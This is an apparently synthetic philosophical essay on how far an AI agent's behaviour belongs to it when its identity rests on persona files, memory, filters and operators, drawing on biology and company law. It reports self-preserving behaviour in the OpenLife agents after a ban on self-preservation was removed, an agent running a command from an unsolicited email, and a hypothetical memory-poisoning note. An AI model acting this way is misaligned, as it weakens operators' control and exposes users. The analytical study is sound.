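# Attributing behaviour to systems whose boundaries depend on outside supports

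## What a boundary is, what supports it and what attribution asks

Attribution means connecting a piece of behaviour with whoever or whatever is behind it. For a person or an animal, it usually starts from a body whose edges nobody disputes. Other systems, such as a company or a program acting under an account name, have no such body. Each stays one recognisable thing partly because of the people, files and rules around it, so it is hard to say how much of what it does is its own and how much comes from these supports. Theoretical biologists, philosophers, causation researchers and lawyers have each worked on part of the problem. AI agents, programs in which a language model picks and carries out a series of actions with little human direction, have made it a practical one, because anyone with access can list an agent's supports and change or remove them one at a time.

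### One agent on two days

Suppose an AI agent writes posts for a public discussion site. Its text comes from a large language model that a company hosts, and the agent's owner pays for each call. A persona file gives the agent a name, a character and some house rules. A memory store keeps notes from one session to the next. A timer wakes the agent every hour, and nothing runs in between. Drafts go through an output filter, a second program that blocks abusive text. Drafts that pass the filter wait ten minutes, during which the operator, who set up the system, can veto them. The platform has rules against harassment and can suspend the account.

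On Monday a stranger mocks one of the agent's posts, and another user urges the agent to publish an attack on the stranger's character. The agent replies that it does not attack private people, and publishes nothing. On Tuesday the same user asks again, and the agent publishes the attack.

("Replies" and "publishes" describe outputs. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, attach the same caution to "plans" and "negotiates": such words pick out a pattern of behaviour and its effects, and imply no human-like intent.)

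The word "it" in that story does not clearly refer to any one thing. The model is the obvious candidate, but the same model is serving thousands of other customers at the same moment. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) does not count such models as agents; on its definitions, a model becomes more agent-like as somebody adds prompts, memory, tools and planning steps. So perhaps "it" is the model together with the persona file and the memory. Whether "it" also includes the filter is unclear. If the filter stops an abusive draft, it is a little odd either to say that the agent declined to publish or to deny it.

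Lawyers have begun to face the same puzzle. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that spawns seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection, consults another firm's model, sends out a cluster of cheap open-source agents, and ends up routing the family's traffic through a defence contractor's network. They find no ready answer to how many AI actors the story contains, and existing rules do not supply one. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess the risk that a model will evade human control, but does not specify how to attribute the evasion when the model is running as millions of instances. The same question arises when Anthropic tries to give its model Claude good goals, because "Claude" could mean the base model, each deployment, or each conversation.

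### Three questions about Tuesday

Attribution is difficult partly because "who did it?" can mean several things. An engineer who asks it probably wants a causal attribution, which identifies the parts of the system or its surroundings that produced the post. Someone deciding whether to trust the agent or its owner again wants to know on whom the post reflects badly, which is a question of credit and blame. The stranger who reads the post wants to know who is answerable for it, meaning who has to explain it, take it down and perhaps pay.

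*A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior (2026)* defines agent behaviour partly by its causes. The behaviour must be traceable, at least in principle, to the mechanisms that generate it, even if investigators can only partly observe those mechanisms. Under this definition, a model's answer to a single query is evidence about the model, and it counts as agent behaviour once it is part of an unfolding task or exchange. Tuesday's post qualifies because it came out of a two-day exchange.

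Answerability differs from causation because people can assign it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood (2025)* treats personhood itself as a bundle of obligations that a society can assign and rearrange to solve particular problems, such as harm from an agent with no owner, without first settling what an AI really is. But calling the timer the author of the post would not make it the author, however convenient that would be.

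Often the three answers land on the same party, which is why people run them together. Suppose that on Monday night the operator added a line to the persona file: never let a critic have the last word. The edit explains the difference between the two days, the result reflects on the operator, and the operator ought to answer for it. (Even here the fit is imperfect. If most models would have refused in spite of that line, then this model's readiness to go along is part of the explanation too, and reflects on it or on the company that trained it.)

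Now suppose that the operator changed nothing, but the user who had been egging the agent on planted a false note in the memory store that the stranger had agreed to a mock feud. The agent acted differently on Tuesday than on Monday because of the note. The user who planted it is mainly to blame. But the stranger may never find that user, and most people would expect the operator, who runs the account and can remove the post, to do so and apologise, even though the operator neither wrote the attack nor wanted it.

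Explanation, credit and accountability can also have different answers for Monday's good behaviour. Suppose the model did write an attack on Monday, but the filter caught it and sent a stock refusal instead. Readers of the site would see what they saw before. But the filter would now explain the restraint, whoever installed it would have the better claim to the credit, and nobody would have anything to answer for, since the stranger came to no harm.

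Sometimes even the causal question has no clear answer. Reid and colleagues use the term "diffuse causation" for harm that results from many individually reasonable actions, with no single decisive step. They have several interacting agents in mind, but the term can also apply to one agent with enough outside supports. A slightly combative persona file, a filter tuned to spare satire and an operator who had gone to bed could together have produced Tuesday's post.

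### Boundaries, supports and operators

A boundary is the division between what counts as the system and what counts as its surroundings. It need not be a physical edge. Draw it round the running model alone, and the persona file lies outside, as a text that something has to feed in afresh at every waking. Draw it round the model, the persona file and the memory store, and all three are parts. (Some theorists hold that placing the line always depends partly on the observer.)

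Anything outside a system's boundary counts as outside support if it helps keep the system distinct, working or within limits. The agent's account, with its one name and one password, helps keep it distinct from everyone else on the platform. The timer and the hosting company's computers keep it working, and the filter and the veto keep it within limits. What counts as support depends on where the boundary is drawn. For example, the persona file supports the running model but is part of the larger agent.

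Writers on AI mostly say "scaffold", but they disagree on what it covers. Chan and colleagues use it for any method that structures the calls to an AI system to help it pursue goals. Reid and colleagues distinguish a harness, which runs the loop of planning, acting and observing, from a scaffold, which adds tools, memory and access to services. Boer and Sileno (2018), in *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, a chapter they have since revised to cover AI agents, use both words for a single layer that manages memory, executes tool calls, recovers from errors and enforces security limits. It is simplest to use "harness" for all the software that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools and manages its memory. "Outside support" is a wider term that also includes people and rules. A persona file is a text file that the harness loads at the start of each session and that describes who the agent is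 and how it should behave.

The operator is the person or organisation that sets up and runs the system. Chan and colleagues divide the parties behind an agent more finely, into developers, deployers, users, compute providers and tool providers, and one hobbyist can fill several of these roles. The operator in the example is a user because it gives the system instructions. It is also a developer, because their definition of developers includes the people who build the scaffolding as well as those who train the model. The hosting company is a deployer, and perhaps also a developer and compute provider.

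A boundary here is what separates an agent from its surroundings, though in everyday speech the word often means a rule of conduct, as when someone sets boundaries with a colleague. The persona file's instruction to leave private people alone is a rule of that kind. If it were deleted, the agent might behave worse, but the separation between the agent and its surroundings would not change. The two senses are easy to confuse because one support can serve both purposes. The persona file contains rules of conduct and also supplies the name and character that distinguish this agent from every other use of the same model.

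A boundary also doesn't settle personal identity over time, that is, whether Tuesday's agent is the same one as Monday's. If the hosting company had swapped in a newer model overnight, people would disagree about that. *This Is So Claude! (2026)*, a paper on how people recognise an AI's character, describes Beckmann and Butlin's proposal that a change of model breaks the old "virtual instance" even though the user's conversation continues. It also cites a list of six things that "an AI self" might mean, including the weights (the numbers that training fixes inside a model), a single instance, a lineage of models, a character, and the whole system in its setting. Whatever one's view of identity, one can still ask whether the filter was part of what published the post on Tuesday. Both questions matter for punishment or reward, because blaming Wednesday's agent for Tuesday's post assumes that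 it is the same agent.

Getting a boundary wrong has practical consequences. Arbel and colleagues tell a story of identical twins, Anna and Betty, in which Anna gets the blame whenever either misbehaves. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will never restrain Betty, and the law should treat them as two agents. But the law should treat them as a single agent if each is happy so long as one of them gets her way, because punishing only one then achieves nothing. Arbel and colleagues conclude that legal boundaries between AI agents have to follow the structure of the agents' goals. That seems right for deterrence, but a different boundary may be better for explaining what happened or deciding whom it reflects on.

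### A cell and a company

A living cell is the standard example of a system that maintains its own boundary, a kind of self-production that some biologists call autopoiesis. The membrane holds the cell's chemicals close enough together to react, and the reactions supply the material for rebuilding the membrane. The cell still depends on its surroundings. It needs food and a tolerable temperature, and in a laboratory dish it needs a technician, but the technician does not make the membrane. When a bacterium in the dish swims toward a drop of sugar, we attribute the swimming to the bacterium rather than the technician, even though the technician kept it alive and may have caused the movement by adding the sugar.

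A company is nearly the opposite case. According to the official note on section 16 of the *Companies Act 2006*, a British company becomes on registration "a legal person in its own right", distinct from the members who own it and the directors who manage it. A statute and a registrar's certificate bring this about, rather than anything that goes on inside the firm, and the company's charter then lays down how it may act. In the House of Lords' *Salomon v A Salomon & Co Ltd* (1896), the classic authority, one of the judges reasoned that the law should recognise only this artificial existence, apart from the motives or conduct of individual members. Lord Hoffmann was blunter a century later, in a passage that The Civil Litigator's *attribution of fraud* (2010) quotes: "A company exists because there is a rule (usually in a statute)". He added that such a rule would make little sense without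 others, which he called the rules of attribution, to lay down which acts count as the company's.

In *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), an appeal from New Zealand, the Privy Council had to decide whether a Hong Kong investment firm knew about a purchase made by two of its employees. Koo, the chief investment officer, and Ng, a senior portfolio manager, had used funds under the firm's management to buy a large holding in a New Zealand company. They had authority to trade, but the board and the managing director knew nothing of the purchase. New Zealand law required a holder who knew of a stake that large to give notice, and the firm gave none. Normally a company's constitution, company law and the general rules of agency decide whose knowledge counts as the company's. The judges held that where those rules would defeat the purpose of a particular law,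 a court has to work out a special rule from that law's wording and policy. They applied this approach and found that Koo's knowledge counted as the firm's, whether or not he could be described as its directing mind, so the firm had broken the law.

The UK Supreme Court's decision in *Jetivia SA and another v Bilta (UK) Limited (in liquidation) and others* (2015) shows that the same conduct can count as a company's for one purpose and not for another. Bilta's liquidators alleged that its two directors, one of them its only shareholder, had used it for a fraud in carbon-credit trading that left it owing more than £38 million in value added tax. The liquidators sued in Bilta's name, and a Swiss company accused of helping argued that Bilta could not sue over the directors' wrongdoing because it was Bilta's own. The court refused to attribute the wrongdoing to Bilta in that claim, but accepted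 that courts might do so in many other kinds of proceeding. Lord Neuberger said that the answer must depend on the nature and factual context of the claim. The directors' conduct is the same in all these proceedings, which differ in what somebody wants to establish and against whom.

Company law is a good model of answerability but a poor model of causation. The judges in *Meridian* decided what the investment firm had to answer for, rather than discovering that it had a mind of its own.

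### The tempting inference

Because the system depends so heavily on outsiders to keep it in being, one could quickly conclude that its behaviour is theirs. The operator chose the model, wrote the persona file, keeps the timer running and could have used the veto. Without the operator there would be no agent, so by this reasoning the attack on the stranger was the operator's doing.

Reid and colleagues come close to this in their glossary, where they define a principal as the party, human or corporate, that authorises an agent to act and to whom everything the agent does is "ultimately attributed". That is a sensible stipulation for a framework on governing organisations, since somebody has to be findable when things go wrong. As a general claim about behaviour, it would settle by definition a question that needs an argument. The legal scholar Jack Balkin, whom Arbel and colleagues quote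 as an opponent, holds that the key question for law is how to allocate rights and duties among human beings when AI systems cause injury. He may well be right, but that would settle only who is answerable.

Companies are a problem for this inference. Parliament and the registrar keep every English company in existence, but nobody attributes Bilta's alleged fraud to the registrar. A defender can reply that the registrar does not direct a company's business, whereas an operator can rewrite a persona file at will. That difference is real, but the argument then rests on control rather than on keeping the system in existence. Also, a fact about what keeps a system in existence does not establish a claim about one act. The timer and the hosting company's computers ran on both days. The agent needed them for both the refusal and the attack, so they do not explain why it refused on Monday and attacked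 on Tuesday.

Arbel and colleagues compare AI agents to employees. If a Wal-Mart employee goes on a murderous rampage, they argue, the law may hold Wal-Mart liable where a manager ordered the killing or could easily have prevented it, but a legal system that could reach only Wal-Mart, and never the employee, would be perverse. They apply the same reasoning to AI agents because an agent's goals come from its training data, its rewards, its system prompt (the provider's standing instructions), the user's request and the environment, and are a copy of neither the user's goals nor the creator's. The parallel is weakest on dependence on outside support, which matters most here. An employee remains the same person outside work without Wal-Mart's help, whereas the agent in the example does not run until the timer starts it and has no name or character until the harness loads a file. The inference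 rests on an unargued assumption about whether this difference changes any of the three answers.

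## How a system keeps up its own boundary

A bacterium's membrane is a double layer of fatty molecules. The cell itself makes new ones to replace those that get damaged or drift off, and to enlarge the membrane as it grows. Sugar and other food enter through proteins in the membrane that act as channels or pumps. Inside, enzymes (proteins that speed up particular reactions) break the food down, and the cell uses the energy to build new membrane, enzymes, channels and pumps. If something punctures the membrane, the contents leak out and become too dilute to react, and soon the cell can no longer mend the hole. If the reactions stop first, the membrane lasts for a while and then breaks up too.

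The word *autopoiesis*, from the Greek for self-making, comes from the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who introduced it in the early 1970s. On their definition, an autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components. The components, by interacting, keep regenerating the network that produced them, and they also make it a concrete unit in space, with an edge. Allopoiesis is the opposite, a process whose product is something other than the system itself. A car factory is allopoietic because it makes cars, and cars do not rebuild factories. (Even this depends on where the line goes. If the system includes the suppliers, the workers and the customers whose money pays for repairs, it starts to look self-producing.)

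### Closure of constraints

A circular process does not necessarily maintain itself. Rain fills rivers, rivers fill the sea, and the sea evaporates into clouds that bring rain, but the water cycle does not produce itself as a cell does. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, object that this difference was never made explicit in the theory of autopoiesis. Their account, which Mossio also developed with the philosopher Alvaro Moreno, starts from the work of the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen.

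Rosen borrowed Aristotle's distinction between a material cause, which a process transforms, and an efficient cause, which does the transforming. When an enzyme turns one chemical into another, the starting chemical is the material cause and the enzyme the efficient cause. Rosen claimed that a material system is an organism if and only if it is "closed to efficient causation", meaning that the system itself produces all the efficient causes within it. By this definition, an organism can take in food from outside but must make the enzymes that process it.

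Montévil and Mossio think this is right but too abstract to apply, because it gives biologists little help in identifying the efficient causes in a real cell. They replace "efficient cause" with "constraint". In a process that turns A into B over a period τ, a thing C is a constraint if it affects how B comes about and the features of C that have this effect are the same after τ as before. An enzyme is a constraint because the reaction runs much faster with it and leaves it intact. Blood vessels are also constraints, because they steer oxygen to the neighbourhood of every cell and keep their shape. The length of τ matters, because vessels that keep their shape while the blood circulates once will change over months. Fuel is not a constraint on the process that burns it, because the process uses it up.

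Constraints wear out over longer periods, and something has to replace them. When an enzyme breaks down, ribosomes (the cell's protein-building machinery) make another by following a strand of messenger RNA, which they do not consume. The ribosomes and the RNA are therefore constraints on the process that makes the enzyme, and the enzyme depends on them. Stuart Kauffman, another source for the theory, compared cells with steam engines. An engine's cylinder channels expanding steam into useful work, but that work does not build the cylinder, whereas the work done in a cell builds the constraints that channel it.

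A set of constraints is closed when each member depends directly on at least one other member and helps to produce at least one other, and when the set does not fall apart into two closed sets. Montévil and Mossio illustrate this with five constraints. C2, C3 and C4 maintain one another. C1 depends on the others but helps to produce none of them, while C5 helps to produce the others but depends on none of them. Only C2, C3 and C4 make up the system, and C1 and C5 belong to its surroundings. The definition thus gives a criterion for drawing a boundary, at least in principle. (Nobody has a complete list of the constraints in any real organism.)

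The water cycle is not a closed set of constraints, because clouds and rivers turn into one another without constraining one another. The ground and the sun shape the whole cycle from outside. A candle flame comes closer. Its heat melts the wax, the wick draws the liquid up, and the heat vaporises the wax, which burns and gives off more heat. But the flame does not make the wick, and slowly destroys it. A convection cell is a roll of moving fluid, such as forms in a thin layer of oil heated from below, where hot oil rises and cooler oil sinks. The roll carries along the oil it consists of, so one might generously call its shape a constraint that keeps itself going. But each member of a closed set has to depend on another member, and the roll's shape is the only candidate. The stove supplies the heat and the pan supplies the walls. In a living cell, by contrast, the membrane, the ribosomes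 and many enzymes all help replace one another.

This does not settle whether flames and convection cells determine themselves in some simpler way. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, call the question controversial for all such systems, whose order lasts only as long as energy flows through them. They are more confident that closure itself is highly unlikely outside biology.

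### Why a stake might matter

Closure and autopoiesis are both all-or-nothing. A well-fed bacterium and one with an hour's reserves left qualify equally, so with only these concepts we can describe the second as alive but not as doing badly. Di Paolo, in *Autopoiesis, adaptivity, teleology, agency* (2005), added adaptivity, an organism's capacity to regulate itself with respect to the conditions under which it can survive. An adaptive system responds as it nears the limits of those conditions, early enough to avoid crossing them. A hungry bacterium does this when it swims towards sugar.

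Many theorists in this tradition link agency to self-maintenance. A thermostat that lets a room freeze has failed only by the standard of whoever wanted the room warm, and the thermostat itself is unharmed. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, make a similar point about flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells, which can all hold steady although the norms for doing so come from different places. A starving bacterium that swims away from sugar is making a mistake whether or not anybody is watching, because it will fall apart if it carries on. The argument's conclusion is that only a system whose existence depends on what it does can succeed or fail by its own standard.

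Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde turned this line of thought into a definition in *Defining Agency* (2009). They thought the usual definitions were too loose. A well-known AI textbook, for instance, applies the word "agent" to whatever we can regard as sensing its surroundings and doing something to them, which would include a thermostat. Their definition instead sets three conditions.

- **Individuality.** The system must mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and his co-authors quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that an artefact has its identity on loan from the people who recognise it, whereas an organism owns its identity.
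- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system as a whole must be the source of its activity. Supplying the energy is not the test, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and steers with slight movements, and gliding still seems to be something the bird does. Nor can an isolated mechanism inside the system be in charge, which would seem to exclude the tremor of a patient with Parkinson's disease.
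- **Normativity.** The system must regulate its activity in relation to some norm.

An agent is an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its exchanges with its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so. Very simple proto-cells can meet this definition, which does not restrict agency to living things.

Their main argument for the individuality condition is that the alternative leads to a regress. If an agent's identity depended on an observer, that observer, also an agent, would need another observer to give it an identity, and so on without end. This is a good reason to think that some agents define themselves, but it does not show that all of them must. A registrar gives a company its identity, and the regress stops there because the registrar is a living person. Denying that companies are agents therefore requires a further argument.

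### Oxygen, parents, gut microbes and dialysis

Organisms also depend on outside help. People need oxygen, gut bacteria and years of parental care, and some need dialysis. If depending on outside help ruled out self-maintenance, nothing would count as maintaining itself.

The standard reply is that a system can be closed without being independent. Montévil and Mossio stress that a closed system is always open to matter and energy, and that it works under conditions that include some outside constraints. Oxygen is an easy case because the body uses it up, which makes it a material rather than a constraint. Parents are only a slightly harder case. Montévil and Mossio consider a group in which some people hunt and others cook. They suggest that the members probably depend on the hunting only indirectly, because other processes must follow it before anyone's body benefits, whereas closure requires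 direct dependence. Feeding a baby looks similar, because the baby's own cells turn the milk into new tissue. Barandiaran and colleagues likewise say in a footnote that a self-defined identity "does not happen in a vacuum" and needs ties to others to develop and survive.

Gut bacteria are a harder case. They break down food that human enzymes cannot, and they rely on their host for somewhere to live. If each side depends directly on the other, the closed set contains both, and strictly speaking neither is closed by itself. For such partnerships, Montévil and Mossio propose starting with a small volume inside one organism, enlarging it, and counting the new dependencies between constraints that each increase takes in. The number rises through the organism, drops sharply at its edge and rises again when the volume reaches the next organism, so the drops mark the boundaries. They work this through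 for two idealised cells side by side and call the treatment preliminary. The boundaries would be much less clear for bacteria spread along the length of a gut. Another drawback is that closure, originally a yes-or-no property, now comes in degrees.

Dialysis is the hardest of these cases. A person whose kidneys have failed might spend four hours, three times a week, connected to a machine that pumps blood past an artificial membrane. Waste passes through the membrane, while blood cells and most proteins stay behind. This cleans the blood, and the membrane works the same way at the end of the session as at the start, so it is a constraint by Montévil and Mossio's definition. The membrane replaces one of the body's own constraints, but the body does nothing to build or repair it.

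Closure allows a system to depend on both outside materials and outside constraints, and the dialysis machine counts as a constraint, not a material. The patient's heart, lungs, liver and blood vessels still maintain one another, which satisfies the definition of closure even without the kidneys. But the definition is very easy to satisfy, because it doesn't limit how many constraints may lie outside the system or how vital they may be. A patient who also needed a ventilator, a pacemaker and a feeding line would still meet it, provided that some closed core remained.

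Under a stricter definition, which requires a system to produce every constraint it needs, a dialysis patient would no longer count as self-maintaining. If agency required self-maintenance in this sense, a letter the patient wrote to his daughter would not be his act, which is absurd.

The definition of agency in *Defining Agency* works better because it requires only that an agent contribute to sustaining itself. A patient who watches his salt and keeps his appointments regulates his exchanges with his environment and lives longer as a result, so it seems right to count him as an agent. But this means that a full agent can depend, from week to week, on a device that other people build, run and could switch off. Dependence on outside support therefore cannot disqualify a system from agency. The remaining difference is that the patient has a living core with something to lose, and a company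 or a program may not.

### Whether an act needs a stake

The usual account of action in philosophy has no such requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard conception explains action in terms of intention, and the standard theory explains intentional action as something that the agent's mental states and events cause. On this view the letter is the patient's because his beliefs and wishes led him to write it. His metabolism kept him alive to write it, but it is not what makes the act his. (The encyclopedia adds that some beings incapable of intentional action seem to be genuine agents too, which leaves room for bacteria.)

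The difficulty is sharper for a hunger striker, who succeeds by his own standard each time he refuses a meal, even though he fails by the standard of bodily self-maintenance. A defender of the stake argument can answer that he is maintaining something other than his body, such as a commitment or a way of life. The tradition has room for this answer, since *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces agency from self-maintaining proto-cells to human autonomy. But if a pattern of commitments can be at stake, having a metabolism no longer settles which systems have a stake. One would have to ask what pattern each system keeps going and how much of that work it does itself.

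Another example is a chess program that gives up its queen to force a win. The standard of success comes from the rules of chess and the people who built the program, and losing would not harm the program. Yet the move came from the program's search, and the power supply no more explains it than the hourly timer explains Tuesday's post. What produced the move would be the same even if a defender of the stake argument called it an output rather than an act. The stake argument therefore has little bearing on causal attribution. It is more relevant to credit and blame, where it matters whether a system failed by its own standard or someone else's.

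López-Díaz and Gershenson report that theorists of biological agency have reached no consensus on when a self-organising or goal-directed system becomes an agent. They argue that self-maintenance is not enough, and that agency begins when a system adjusts how it interacts with its environment in light of possible futures.

### OpenLife

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried to give six AI agents a stake. The agents' only assigned task was to keep themselves going. The researchers used OpenClaw, an open-source harness that runs a language model on a schedule and loads its persona files, which the agents could revise. They added background programs for memory, perception, reflection and building new tools. The memory was a network of short statements, joined by links that the model judged and weighted. After about ten weeks, the main part of the first agent's network had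 2,690 nodes and 10,210 links.

The researchers call the agents' budget a metabolism. Every call to the model costs money, and an agent with nothing left counts as dead. The starting balance was $600, and to keep running after that was spent, an agent had to earn money on the ordinary internet.

No agent earned enough to replace what it spent. Early on, a timer woke the first agent, sami, every five minutes, and sami spent most of its daily budget waking up at night and going back to sleep, until the researchers lengthened the interval. The agents posted in bulk and got little response, and websites blocked their attempts to make money. One agent, liv, accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent it. The agents then started keeping a trust level for each contact. They wrote essays, and one composed more than a thousand pieces of music.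 From 9 May the researchers paid a basic income of $15 a day. In mid-June, on day 85, a stranger bought a short book of sami's essays for $5, a third of one day's basic income.

Masumori and colleagues attribute this failure partly to the agents, which were competent at solving problems they were given but much weaker at finding problems whose solution would keep them going. They also attribute it to the internet, where phone checks and tests for human users block an agent acting for itself. The second explanation is fair, since a bacterium would not survive long without food either.

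The agents did become more active. The researchers counted a message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous fifteen minutes, and the share of such messages rose steeply after late April. But in late April the researchers had also deleted a standing instruction not to pursue self-preservation and told the agents that they were "artificial life, living in the real world". Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of this change from the agents' own development. The change is an obvious possible cause of any self-preserving behaviour that followed. The model's training is another, if it had left a tendency that the deleted instruction was suppressing.

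The agents also became easier to tell apart by the text they produced unprompted. A statistical comparison showed almost no separation in early April and clear separation by mid-May, although the agents still sounded alike in conversation with one another. This shows that an observer can sort the agents' output, as one could sort the output of two newspapers, which is weaker than individuality in Barandiaran's sense.

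The researchers continued to open accounts, repair failures, make changes that the agents asked for and pay the allowance, and they could halt any agent. They claim neither closure nor autopoiesis for the system, and the way the budget worked supports this. A starving cell falls apart because its membrane and enzymes decay and it can no longer replace them. When an OpenLife agent's balance reaches zero, its files stay on the disk and the model is intact. The agent is dead only because the researchers' rule counts it as dead, and when the agents could not cover their costs, the researchers paid for them. Other people also keep the dialysis patient alive, but if they stopped, the waste in his blood would kill him regardless of any rule.

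## How outside supports keep a system's boundary in place

One way to sort outside supports, though not a standard one, is to ask what the system would lose if one support disappeared and everything else stayed the same. If the OpenLife researchers had stopped paying for calls to the model, their agents would have gone silent. If one agent had lost its persona file, it would have kept posting, but probably as a different character.

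| Job | Examples | What the system loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Constituting | A persona file; a company's registration | Its identity as this agent or this company |
| Restoring | Reloading notes at each session; a company's minutes and accounts | Its continuity with its own past |
| Restraining | Filters, permissions and platform rules; a regulator | Its limits |
| Enabling | Computing power, tools and accounts; a bank loan | Its reach, meaning what it can do |

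The removal question should distinguish temporary losses from lasting ones. Cutting the power takes away everything at once, including the agent's name, notes and limits, but these return when the power comes back and the harness loads the same files. The power supply therefore enables the agent but does not make it who it is.

Some designers of AI agents already build along similar lines. *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for personal assistants, keeps a "soul" file that defines who the agent is separate from the memory of what it knows, because agents that mix the two behave unpredictably as their memory grows. *Synergy* (2026) also counts what an agent can do and whom it knows as part of its identity, so taking away its tools or contacts would partly change who it is. This broader sense of identity matters less for attribution. Nobody doubts that a pianist who loses a hand is the same man who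 gave the earlier concerts, even if people say the loss partly changed who he is.

### Losing a persona

Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, tested what happens when a constituting support goes missing. He began with a real failure in an agent called Paul, which ran Claude Opus 4.5 on a customised version of OpenClaw, the harness that OpenLife also used. In February 2026, the harness woke the agent for a series of scheduled checks to see whether anything needed doing. Paul's user then sent an ordinary greeting over the chat service Discord. The reply referred to Paul as somebody else and denied having direct access to Discord.

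Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repetitive checks had crowded out the persona. But nothing went wrong in 46 tests with the persona text in place, including an exact replay of the incident. He then read the harness's source code and found that it supplied the persona text when opening a session but not when resuming one. In one two-turn test, the standing instructions shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478 on the second turn, while the conversation history stayed intact.

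This let Fraile Navarro remove the persona text without changing the history. When the harness supplied the text on every turn, none of 20 sessions failed. When it supplied the text only once, 37 of 40 did. In those sessions, the agent treated Paul as a third party, failed to recognise that it was in a chat with its user, or leaked a code word meant for the scheduler. Fifteen scheduled checks did no more damage than one. In five conversations, Fraile Navarro restored the text partway through, and all five agents resumed answering as Paul.

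The history in the failed sessions still contained plenty about Paul. Fraile Navarro therefore distinguishes a represented identity, which is available somewhere in the text, from an enacted one, which the model attaches to the word "I". The difference can be hard to spot. When the user contradicted the failed agents, about a third returned to normal conversation. But in a later batch of 18 agents that had recovered in this way, only one identified itself as Paul when asked who was talking, against all 17 agents that had kept the persona text. (He revised the scoring categories after the coders disagreed. The original ones gave none of 18 against 15 of 17, which is much the same result.)

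The experiment covers one persona and one model, and the missing block also held the scheduler's instructions and details of the chat channel. Restoring the block without an explicit mention of Discord worked just as well, which rules out that mention as the cause but not the other details. The persona also survived in all 20 sessions where a rich conversation with a person, rather than a scheduled check, came just before the text disappeared, so conversation can keep the persona in place for a while. Agents that lost their persona typically identified themselves as Claude, the model's default character from training, so removing a persona file leaves the agent with a different identity that its owner did not choose.

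Persona files also shape style. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran thirteen agents for a week on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. Four persona files on the same model produced average post lengths from 9 to 261 words, whereas different models with the default persona file ranged only from 92 to 216. This is good evidence that the file influences conduct, but weaker evidence about identity, because one line setting a word limit could have a similar effect.

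### A stored rule that does nothing

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so an agent built on one has to be restored each time. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes Ada, an agent whose harness inserts an identity document and relevant memories into the model's input and never changes the model. The document includes six of Ada's past replies as samples of its style, so the same text helps both to constitute Ada and to restore it.

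A memory can exist without doing this job, and Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, offer a formal model of how that happens. They describe an agent's state at one moment as

s = (C, M, π, D)

where C is the context window, meaning the text that the model is processing. M is the memory store, π is a list of on/off policy settings, and D is the set of documents that a search has just brought in. Calling the model changes C, saving a note changes M, a search changes D, and using a tool may change any of them.

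An identity in this model is a set of ingredients, such as a name, a role and a rule. An ingredient is active if it is present in s in a way that can affect the next call to the model. The model's output depends on its weights and on the text in front of it, so a note that stays in M has no effect. (One clause of the definition seems to count a note as active merely because it exists in M. But Perrier and Bennett's own example, a privacy rule that stays in the store, counts as inactive, which fits the rest of their account better.)

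On Sunday, the operator of the discussion-site agent tells it never to name anyone's employer, and the agent saves the rule as a note. M then holds that rule, a list of the stranger's old jokes and some advice on answering mockery. On Tuesday, a user asks for an attack on the stranger. The harness searches M for notes that resemble the request and finds the jokes and the advice, so D contains only those two. The harness builds C from the persona file, the request and the two notes, and the model writes a post that names the stranger's employer.

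The rule was in M throughout, but it was in neither C nor D, and no setting in π enforced it. If someone had deleted it on Monday, C would have been identical, and the model would have been just as likely to name the employer. The better explanation is that the search failed to find the rule, though an investigator who saw it in the store could easily conclude that the agent knew it and broke it.

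In ordinary use, a model running in OpenClaw may not receive all of its memory and persona files. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt* documentation, the harness shortens files that exceed a size limit before inserting them into the prompt, while the full memory file stays on disk. A rule in the missing part has no effect unless the model opens or searches the file. When an OpenClaw agent starts a helper agent for part of a task, the harness does not give the helper the persona file.

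Even if every ingredient is present at some point, they may not all be present at the same time. Perrier and Bennett define two conditions over a window of several steps.

- **Occurrence:** for each ingredient, there is some step in the window at which it is active.
- **Co-instantiation:** there is a single step in the window at which all the ingredients are active.

Suppose an agent's name is active at one step, its role at the next and its rule at the one after. The agent can pass a quiz on all three and still never act with all three in force. Ordinary tests of whether an agent remembers who it is mostly measure occurrence, where each ingredient is active at some point in a window, rather than co-instantiation, where all of them are active at the same step. Over many windows, the share with co-instantiation can't exceed the share with occurrence. Adding more memory can make co-instantiation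 less likely, because long passages from a search may push part of the persona out of a limited context window. Even when co-instantiation occurs early in a long window, some ingredients might be gone by the time the agent acts, so the step at which it chooses matters most.

Paul's case also shows that being in the text is not enough, since the model identified itself as Claude even though Paul's name and history were in C. Perrier and Bennett partly allow for this. They require an ingredient to be effectively present, and they note that models use long contexts unevenly. But their definition for text requires only that the words appear in C, and the experiment suggests that it also matters where they appear and what comes just before.

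### Limits and reach

An output filter can block an abusive post even if the model has never received any text about the filter. A setting that disables the posting tool works in the same way. Perrier and Bennett's claim that an ingredient missing from the model's text cannot constrain the next action is therefore too broad. It holds for a rule in a persona file, which works only by influencing what the model writes.

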